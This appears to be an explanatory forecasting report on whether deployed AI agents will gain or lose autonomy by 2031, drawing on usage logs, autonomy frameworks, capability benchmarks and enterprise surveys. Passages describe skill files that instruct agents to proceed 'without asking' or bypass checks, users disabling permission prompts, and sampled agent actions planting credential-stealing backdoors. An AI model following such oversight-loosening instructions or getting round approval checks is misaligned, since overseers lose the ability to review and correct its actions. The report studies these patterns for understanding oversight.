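# Will deployed AI agents gain or lose autonomy by 2031?

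## What autonomy means for an agent in use

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. A model, usually a large language model, picks the next step. Ordinary software carries out that step and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model stops. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers, search records and fill in forms. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it does this work without a person directing or checking it. The people and organisations that deploy agents control much of this autonomy, and they can raise or lower it without changing the model. The forecast question is whether they will have raised or lowered it by December 2031, compared with December 2026.

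Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and notes that OpenAI still emphasizes an agent's independence, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools. The choice affects a forecast because, if independence is part of the definition, a system that waits for permission barely counts as an agent. If companies widely reduced their agents' independence out of caution, there would then seem to be fewer agents rather than less autonomous ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, defines agents by their tools, which avoids this problem.

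A tool call is one action that an agent takes through a tool. It is the smallest unit that usage logs count, but it is crude because looking up an order and paying out $400 each count as one call. Capability is what an agent can do successfully in tests, regardless of what its deployer permits. Granted autonomy is what the agent may do without a person approving it first. Effective autonomy is what it does without real human scrutiny, including actions that a person approved without reading. Anthropic uses "deployment overhang" to mean the gap between the autonomy that models could handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice.

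### The refund agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit agents, because fixed rules can't handle the exceptions and context involved. It describes an agent with one tool for tracking orders and another for starting refunds. Suppose a retailer builds this agent and adds a tool for messaging customers. A customer writes that a $90 lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks her photograph against the returns policy and concludes that she should get a refund.

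What happens next depends on what the retailer permits the agent to do. The retailer might withhold the refund tool and use the agent as a drafting aid, which writes a recommendation and a draft reply for an employee who issues the refund herself. Or the agent might fill in the refund, with the software holding it until the employee clicks "approve". Her click answers a permission prompt, a request from the agent's software for a person to allow one action. She is a human in the loop, because the refund isn't issued until she agrees. Or the retailer might let the agent pay refunds of up to $200 immediately and have an auditor check a sample of cases on Friday. A supervisor who also watches the payments as they go out and can step in is a human on the loop. If nobody looks before Friday, the refunds are paid before any person has reviewed them.

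The model and its capability are the same in all three arrangements. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) turns much the same distinctions into formal levels: the agent only recommends, acts after human approval, or acts alone within set bounds. A further level lets it pass some of its authority to other agents.

Granted and effective autonomy can differ in the middle arrangement. Say the employee receives 300 refund requests a day and by mid-afternoon is clicking "approve" without opening them, a case of approval fatigue. The agent still waits for a person's approval, but it is in effect issuing refunds alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the approval is careless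 and how much is sensible approval of harmless commands, and most of the commands probably are harmless. But it does show that an approval step is weak evidence of scrutiny. An agent can also have less effective autonomy than it was granted, as when a supervisor scrutinises a live feed of refunds that nobody had to approve.

### Five levels, named for the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they classify agents by the role that remains for the user. To isolate that role, they give each agent the same model, tools, computer and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

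At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and runs the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over its work at any moment. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent plans and executes the work and asks for her preferences and expertise, but she can steer it only by sending comments and requests. At level 4 she is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password or is about to take a consequential action. At level 5 she is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

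The ladder ranks agents by how much of the work the user takes part in, not by how much harm an unapproved action could do, so level 4, "approver", doesn't cover every agent that needs approval. A refund agent that stops before every tool call sits near the bottom, while one that works up the whole case alone and stops only before payment sits at level 4. Neither agent moves money without a click.

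Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Separating Capability from Permission* that workplaces already separate competence from authority, since an employee may be able to do a task and still need a signature. They describe two agent systems in use at ExxonMobil, which allows each one level less autonomy than it judges the system capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run whole repair workflows unsupervised, but a badly chosen repair can corrupt the data downstream, so a person approves the consequential ones. The other advises engineers on oil wells and may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Under their scheme, the company can raise or lower either system's permitted autonomy without reassessing its capability. Both cases are the company's own accounts, and they show that deliberate restraint happens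 but not how common it is.

Claude Code is a plainer example, because its user can change the level of autonomy with a keystroke. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, the same model can run in a manual mode that prompts before most edits and commands, a planning mode that proposes changes without making them, a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and a mode that bypasses nearly all checks. In another mode, called auto mode, a separate AI model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, but organisations using the product's configuration for American health-privacy rules still start in manual mode.

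Users and the model itself also affect how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic describes autonomy as a property of a deployment, produced jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design. A user can turn off approval prompts, and a model can stop to ask a question when its permissions do not require it to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried to place 30 widely used agents on the five levels, but many spanned several. Agents that businesses build on enterprise platforms were at level 1 or 2 while staff were designing them, but often at levels 3 to 5 once they were live, when an incoming email could trigger one with no person present. The index also found that several products required approval only for risky steps, such as payments and logins in browser agents.

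Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. If the retailer has a managing agent approve each of the refund agent's payments, the refund agent has an approver even though no person has seen the payments. For the forecast, only a person's approval counts, so replacing permission prompts with an automated reviewer raises granted autonomy, even if the reviewer is stricter than the people it replaces.

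### Scoring an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess autonomy by reading the software that surrounds the model, without running the agent. They score that software on two attributes of impact (what the agent could affect) and three of oversight (how far people can direct and monitor it).

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
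|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Impact: environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A sealed container protects the host machine | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
| Oversight: orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a set limit | No set end |
| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
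| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The scheme scores human involvement and the agent's actions separately, while a single ladder combines them. If the refund agent can pay at once instead of waiting for approval, only its score on the human-in-the-loop row changes. Letting it write and run its own code changes its score on the actions row but not the human's role.

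Three raters tried the scheme on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user, though all ten at least kept logs. Agreement between the raters was substantial overall (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poor on the actions row, at 0.30, because developers add their own tools, which are hard to classify. The sample was small, with half the applications picked for popularity and half for particular interest, so it does not represent agents in general. Most developers had kept the framework's default oversight settings, which suggests that whoever writes the defaults determines much of the oversight agents get.

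An agent's code shows only what its makers allow, and it can mislead even about that. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult a person may carry on after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. An agent that talks to its user may also be running several subordinate agents that never do. Feng and colleagues object that reading code misses the interaction between user and agent. They propose running benchmark tasks with a person on standby and adding help until the agent succeeds. But an agent that can finish the tasks unaided scores level 5 even if its deployer makes it ask before every step, so the test tends to measure capability instead of autonomy.

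### Gains and losses by December 2031

Four dimensions of autonomy matter for the forecast, and each can rise while another falls. The first is the share of actions that nobody approved beforehand. The second is how long an agent works before a person steps in. The third is the range of its permissions, which covers the tools, accounts, data and sums of money it can use. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations deploying agents, calls this range an operating envelope and adds time limits and conditions for revoking it. The fourth is the severity and reversibility of the actions that no person reviews. The retailer may recover a mistaken refund, for example, but it cannot unsend an email accusing an honest customer of fraud.

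Range is closest to what Feng and colleagues call agency, as distinct from autonomy. An agent with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with dozens of tools may constantly stop for instructions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats the two as independent axes, with compliance rules limiting agency by keeping some data out of the agent's reach and limiting autonomy by reserving some decisions for people.

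| Dimension | Gain by December 2031 | Loss by December 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions not approved beforehand | People approve a smaller share of comparable actions than in December 2026 | People approve a larger share, or deployers restore prompts they had removed |
| Length of unattended work | Agents routinely carry longer tasks to the end before a person steps in | Deployers impose more frequent stops or shorter runs |
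| Range of permissions | Standing permission extends to more tools, accounts and larger sums | Deployers withdraw tools, close accounts to agents or lower spending limits |
| Severity and reversibility of unreviewed actions | Agents take costlier or permanent actions that no person checks | Deployers confine unreviewed work to cheap actions that they can reverse |

Agents will probably gain autonomy in some respects and lose it in others, because deployers often restrict agents in one respect so they can give them more freedom in another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends combining standing permission for routine, reversible tasks with access rules specific enough to limit an agent to reading certain rows of a database. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. It removes most permission prompts, but Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to outside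 parties, so users who want to do that must leave the mode or run the command themselves.

Some dimensions of autonomy matter more than others. If the share of unapproved actions doubled because agents were reading twice as many files, people would be entrusting them with little more than before. Permission to take severe or irreversible actions without review is a stronger sign of autonomy, but it is also rarer. In early 2026, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled as irreversible, counting both reviewed and unreviewed calls.

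### Why averages mislead

Suppose 100 retailers each let an agent settle 60% of refunds without approval. A year later, all of them have raised this to 70%, while 200 cautious newcomers have adopted the agent and let it settle only 20%. If all the retailers handle the same number of refunds, the average has dropped from 60% to about 37%, although no retailer has reduced its agent's autonomy. The average falls whenever the newcomers' share of all retailers, multiplied by the gap between them and the established users, exceeds the established users' increase. Here the gap is 50 points and the increase is 10, so the average falls if newcomers make up more than a fifth of retailers.

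Something like this probably happened in Claude Code. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed at around 45 seconds over several months, which the company attributes to rapid growth that kept bringing in inexperienced users, who give the agent less latitude. The longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in duration between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Duration is an unreliable measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous.

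Average autonomy can also appear to grow because the mix of companies using agents has changed. If cautious companies gave up on agents after a bad year, the average among the rest would be higher even though none of them had granted more autonomy. The result also depends on what is counted. Anthropic drew one of its samples from individual tool calls, so a programming agent that edits files hundreds of times counts far more than a refund agent that makes three calls. A fair test for 2031 would follow the same deployers doing the same kind of work, and would examine those that grant the most autonomy separately from the typical deployer.

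## What usage logs show about the autonomy people grant

Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on two sources of data. It separates new users from experienced ones, and the longest runs from typical ones, so it is more useful for the forecast than a single average would be. But it doesn't follow the same deployers over time.

Anthropic runs Claude Code itself, so it can follow a whole session and measure how long the agent works, when the user interrupts and whether the user has turned approval off. But almost all of that work is programming. The company's public API, which other businesses use to connect their software to Claude, covers thousands of customers in many industries. Anthropic can't tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it examined tool calls one at a time, along with the instructions and conversation around each. It could judge what an action was and whether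 a person seemed to be involved, but not how long the agent had been running or what it did next.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

The median turn length barely changed, and neither did nearly any other percentile below the 99th. Only the very longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile passed 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes by publication. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the decline, neither of which would mean that users had withdrawn permission: its user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people who had spent the holidays on hobby projects returned to more tightly defined work.

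The rise was also smooth. If better models had caused it, the longest turns should have jumped each time a new model came out, and they didn't. Anthropic infers that users were giving existing models more autonomy. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is not strong. The company plotted a seven-day rolling average, which blurs jumps, and people don't all try harder tasks on the day a model launches. These turns are also only one in a thousand, so a small number of heavy users could change the result.

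Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude graded both difficulty and success. New models also came out during those months, so it's hard to say how much of the drop in interventions came from growing trust and how much from the agent needing less help.

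### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

The rise in automatic approval can itself cause the rise in interruptions. Suppose a programmer approves every edit by hand, as a human in the loop. When Claude proposes to change the wrong file, she refuses the edit and has no reason to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval and becomes a human on the loop, she can object only by interrupting, so her interruptions will go up even if she objects to just as many actions as before.

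Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and for some users they probably are. But people interrupt for different reasons. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. Even when users interrupt 9% of turns, the other 91% run without interruption, and the logs don't show whether anyone was watching them.

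The 20% and 40% figures come from accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February was averaging about five a day. People who use Claude Code that much may have been relaxed about approvals from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase just reflects people finding the setting they wanted.

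Claude also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This matters for any forecast that relies on turn length, because a developer could lengthen turns by training a model to ask fewer questions, without users granting it any more autonomy.

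Anthropic concludes from this evidence that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and it advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, because such a rule would slow down a product it sells. Its data do support the narrower claim that experienced users stop approving each step when they are free to.

### What users write into their settings

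Settings files are better evidence of granted autonomy than how long agents run, because someone chose what is in them. Claude Code lets users write allow-rules, which tell it to run a certain kind of command without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for the shell, the program that carries out typed commands.

Most of those rules are far broader than they look. About 5% of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python or Node. In practice, the two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent, because an interpreter will run whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere.

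Other users switched the checks off more directly. About 62% of users had at least once either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Bypass mode was on at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, a figure that gives more weight to frequent users because it counts sessions rather than people.

The share of users with a shell allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That growth has to slow, because at that rate the share would have reached 100% within a year. Still, users were quickly granting agents more autonomy, and they did so themselves while the default still required them to approve actions.

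Users still rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Many people seem to care about what the agent sets out to do but have little interest in checking each command. Approving a plan is real oversight, but it happens before the agent runs into surprises that might lead it to do something else.

These settings will be harder to interpret in future, because Claude Code ignores the broadest allow-rules in auto mode, where most sessions now start. If fewer sessions now start in bypass mode, people haven't necessarily withdrawn permission, since an automated reviewer may have made bypass mode unnecessary.

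Use has also grown. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Agents can therefore do much more unapproved work in total even if no user loosens their approval settings.

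### A million tool calls

To look beyond programming, Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls.

The 73% includes any action in which a human was involved "in some way", a much weaker condition than approving the action. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, those reporting no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript may contain a message written by a human only because the agent's job is to moderate it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement.

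There is also an error in the opposite direction. A business may have its staff check an agent's output in its own software before anything takes effect, and Anthropic wouldn't see that check. Some of the remaining 27% of calls, where no person is visible, may therefore still be reviewed.

People were less involved in harder work. Claude classified 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as involving a person, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or hunting for unknown security flaws. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Experienced users, who grant more autonomy, may also do more of the complex work.

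Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. The scores are rough and work best for comparing groups.

| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Cryptocurrency trading for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
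| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

In most of these examples, the agents with the most autonomy do dull, low-risk jobs. The backdoors are an exception, but Anthropic believes that many of the calls in its riskiest groups were security tests. It also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place.

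Claude classed 0.8% of the calls in this sample, or about 8,000, as irreversible. The forecast needs the number of irreversible calls that no person checked. Because 27% of all calls had no visible person, that number could be anywhere from zero to all 8,000.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. This concentration is the study's most serious limitation for a forecast about agents in general. A programmer can run the code, compare it with the old version and usually undo the change. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic leaves open whether usage in those fields will develop the same way. The figures also cover only users of one company's models.

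### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

An agent's behaviour also depends on text that its user may never have read. An agent skill is a folder of reusable instructions, built around a file called SKILL.md, that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. People copy skills freely, so one line in a popular skill can affect many agents. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) set out to measure how often such lines loosen or tighten human oversight.

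The study started with 3.8 million SKILL.md files from public GitHub projects. Removing exact copies, files in languages other than English and files that weren't really skills left 1,527,281. The study split these into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, then searched for 36 patterns of wording about oversight, such as "without asking" and "do not stop", which produced 1.37 million candidate lines.

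Keywords alone don't show whether a line loosens or tightens oversight. "Push without confirmation" loosens it as a step in a workflow but tightens it under the heading "Never". Sanko therefore labelled 2,097 lines using a written codebook and the surrounding text. Claude Opus 5.5 independently labelled 1,000 of them, and the two agreed well on the final test set of 400 lines (a kappa of 0.82). The researchers then trained a classifier to label the rest. On the test set, it found 61% of the loosening lines, and 70% of the lines it flagged as loosening were correct. The weakness is that Sanko was the only human coder and settled every disagreement with Claude himself.

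In the hand-labelled sample, 36.4% of the candidate lines tightened oversight and 13.3% loosened it. The classifier found a tightening instruction in 16.9% of skills and a loosening one in 5.8%. The 5.8% figure is probably too low, because the classifier misses more loosening lines than it wrongly flags. About 70% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally, rather than only in cases such as automated tests.

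| What the instruction affects | Example of loosening | Share of loosening lines | Share of tightening lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission flags | Run the command with an option that answers "yes" to every prompt | 33.9% | 2.4% |
| Confirmation | Go ahead without asking the user | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Stopping | Keep working until everything is done | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Safeguards | Save the code without running the usual checks | 7.1% | 13.8% |
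| Reporting | Don't announce each change | 4.5% | 11.3% |
| Consequential actions | Feel free to publish the code | 3.0% | 20.2% |

Loosening was more common in skills that can do more damage. Sanko and Tian compared skills with the same amount of language about oversight. Those that run shell code, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line, and were no more likely to contain a tightening one. But skills that write to a project's version history had twice the odds of containing a tightening line, often a rule against saving changes without approval. Skills that mention passwords or other credentials were less likely to loosen oversight.

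Copying did not make lines that loosen oversight more common, but a small number of authors account for much of the loosening. Among families of near-identical skills that contain such lines, 2.4% account for half of all copies. Of the copies that people edit, 93% keep the original oversight instructions. Cihon and colleagues similarly found that AutoGen developers mostly kept the framework's default settings. A few authors could therefore change how often thousands of agents ask for approval by releasing one new version. Users might not notice, because the better of two open-source security scanners caught only 46% of the loosening lines, and most of what it flagged was something else.

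These counts measure only the text of skills, and agents may not follow it. If Claude Code's own software enforces a permission prompt, the prompt will appear regardless of the skill's instructions, although a skill can sometimes lead an agent to bypass a check. Public projects also contain many skills that nobody runs, and a single snapshot can't show whether loosening is becoming more common. Still, tightening lines outnumber loosening ones by nearly three to one, which suggests that people who write instructions for agents don't mostly want them to stop asking for permission.

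### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic argues that users could safely give its models more autonomy than they do. Claude Code's longest turns last 42 minutes, while METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign that its models can handle significantly more autonomy than users give them.

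METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains what the five hours mean. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

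where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon is thus a measure of difficulty, in units of human time, and the agent's own running time doesn't enter into it. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

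That speed can close the apparent gap. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains about 4.9 hours of human work, which equals Opus 4.5's whole horizon. If it works three times as fast, the turn contains about two hours and a gap remains. Running time can also fall as agents improve. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

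The typical 45-second turn isn't good evidence of an overhang either, because a user who asks for a small fix and gets it in 45 seconds hasn't withheld any autonomy from the agent. Showing an overhang would require cases where a person stopped or checked an agent that would have done the job properly anyway.

The reliability people require before they stop checking an agent also matters. A retailer wouldn't let an agent pay refunds unsupervised if it got half of them wrong. On the curve above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is 0.5. If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* therefore recommends the 80% figure to anyone deciding how much work to hand over without review. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very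 short tasks.

Horizons have grown a great deal since Anthropic made its comparison, and they have become harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's new results in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

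The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Human time also doesn't track difficulty for AI evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

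The larger problem is that METR's older tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, which is seldom true of a whole job. METR's November update added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

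*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from work inside their own companies. For the same models, the horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam extrapolated the horizons from a general index of capability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. A large difference between tidy tests and messy work would still be expected, because METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

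The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole jobs. It measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Despite this large improvement, a client who accepted an agent's work without checking it would still get work below a professional's standard more often than not.

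Agents can probably handle more autonomy than people grant them on short tasks that software can check and people can undo. ExxonMobil, for example, deliberately gives its data-repair system less autonomy than it judges the system could handle. Users have also been loosening their settings fastest on this kind of task. There is much less sign of such a gap for whole projects. Agents fail at more than half of these, which gives deployers a reason to check every one. That reason will weaken if the failure rate keeps falling as it did over the past year.

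## What organisations say in surveys

Surveys cover many firms and kinds of work that one company's logs don't cover, but they record what people say about their agents rather than what the agents do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned people who build agents, and who are therefore closer to them than most survey respondents. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or pilot use.

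### The 2025 baseline

Builders of 60 of these systems reported how many steps their agent ran before a person intervened. Of these agents, 68% ran at most 10 steps, and 47% ran fewer than five. With 60 answers, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Research prototypes ran for many more steps, which suggests that teams reduce an agent's autonomy when they deploy it.

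The main reason was reliability. When asked for their top challenge, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Agents may plan the same job differently each time, so 16 of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval does each step by itself but always follows the sequence its builders chose: it looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

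The builders also struggled to check their agents' work. A programming team can compile and test its agent's code within minutes, but mistakes by the insurance team's agent show up much later, as financial losses or delays for patients. Most teams therefore relied on people to judge the output, and many limited what the agent could do. One team's agent could read live computer systems and write bug reports but couldn't change anything. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed plan, in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

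Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may remain a deliberate design principle even as agents improve. Their evidence on this is mixed. The teams they interviewed were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old, so some of the unreliability those teams worked around has probably gone. But a better model doesn't make an insurer's feedback arrive any sooner, and a firm that can't tell whether its agent is right has little basis for letting it work unsupervised.

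The survey drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks and on events at Berkeley, and Pan and colleagues describe their sample as the leading edge of practice. The survey's step counts also measure only how long agents work unattended. Even an agent that stops after three steps may already have done something consequential, such as sending an email.

In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously (Fortune, 2025). However, a firm can let an agent do a lot without fully trusting it to run core business processes.

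### Six surveys from 2026

The surveys published in 2026 appear to contradict each other. Two suggest that firms are giving agents less autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that VentureBeat, a technology news site, found falling support for letting agents change live systems without human review. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG found far more technology companies barring agents from some high-risk decisions.

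Other surveys suggest the opposite. JumpCloud, a software company, found that the share of organisations giving agents full autonomy over high-risk actions had more than doubled in six months. Krishna (2026) presents this as a warning in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*. In December, EY (2026), another accounting and consulting firm, released a survey conducted with the research company Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that many of the organisations surveyed let agents make important decisions, but few had full controls.

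The remaining two surveys covered everyday practice. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes the results of a survey of technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the market research firm Vanson Bourne, which asked managers at large companies about several kinds of AI.

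| Survey | Date | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, from Plumb | July and August 2026 | Readers and panel members, 140 of them in August | Does your organisation let agents make certain changes to live systems on automated test results alone, or is it building toward that within a year? | 75% in July, 56% in August, among organisations with autonomous agents |
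| KPMG, from Blake | Released October 2026 | Leaders of technology firms | Have you identified high-risk uses where agents may not decide autonomously? | Up from 22% to 67% in one quarter |
| JumpCloud, from Krishna | July 2026 | Organisations, number not given | What review do an agent's high-risk actions get? | No human in the loop: up from 11% to 26% in six months. Human review first: down from 40% to 25% |
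| EY and Oxford Economics, from EconoTimes | December 2026 | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Can agents make or approve material business decisions? Do full controls cover most or all of your agents? | 41% for the first, 6% for the second |
| Stack Overflow, from Salivio | June 2026 | 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries | How often do you let agents complete tasks without human intervention? | 63% rarely or never |
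| Vanson Bourne, from Pogorelec | November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | Can your team's AI act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval? | 54% to 59%, depending on the kind of AI |

### Are firms pulling back?

VentureBeat's total combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building toward doing so. The total would fall if firms shelved those plans, even if no existing agent lost autonomy. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, but this also measures expectations rather than current practice.

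The July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups. A change in seniority, which Plumb considers as an explanation, can't account for the fall. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August one, but they were more permissive than other respondents in July (88%, against 75% overall), so having more of them should have pushed the total up slightly. The figure among decision-makers themselves fell to 61% in August.

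But the groups may have differed in other ways. From July to August, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so VentureBeat probably reached a somewhat different set of firms in August. The share expecting human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability hardly changed, at 31% in July and 30% in August.

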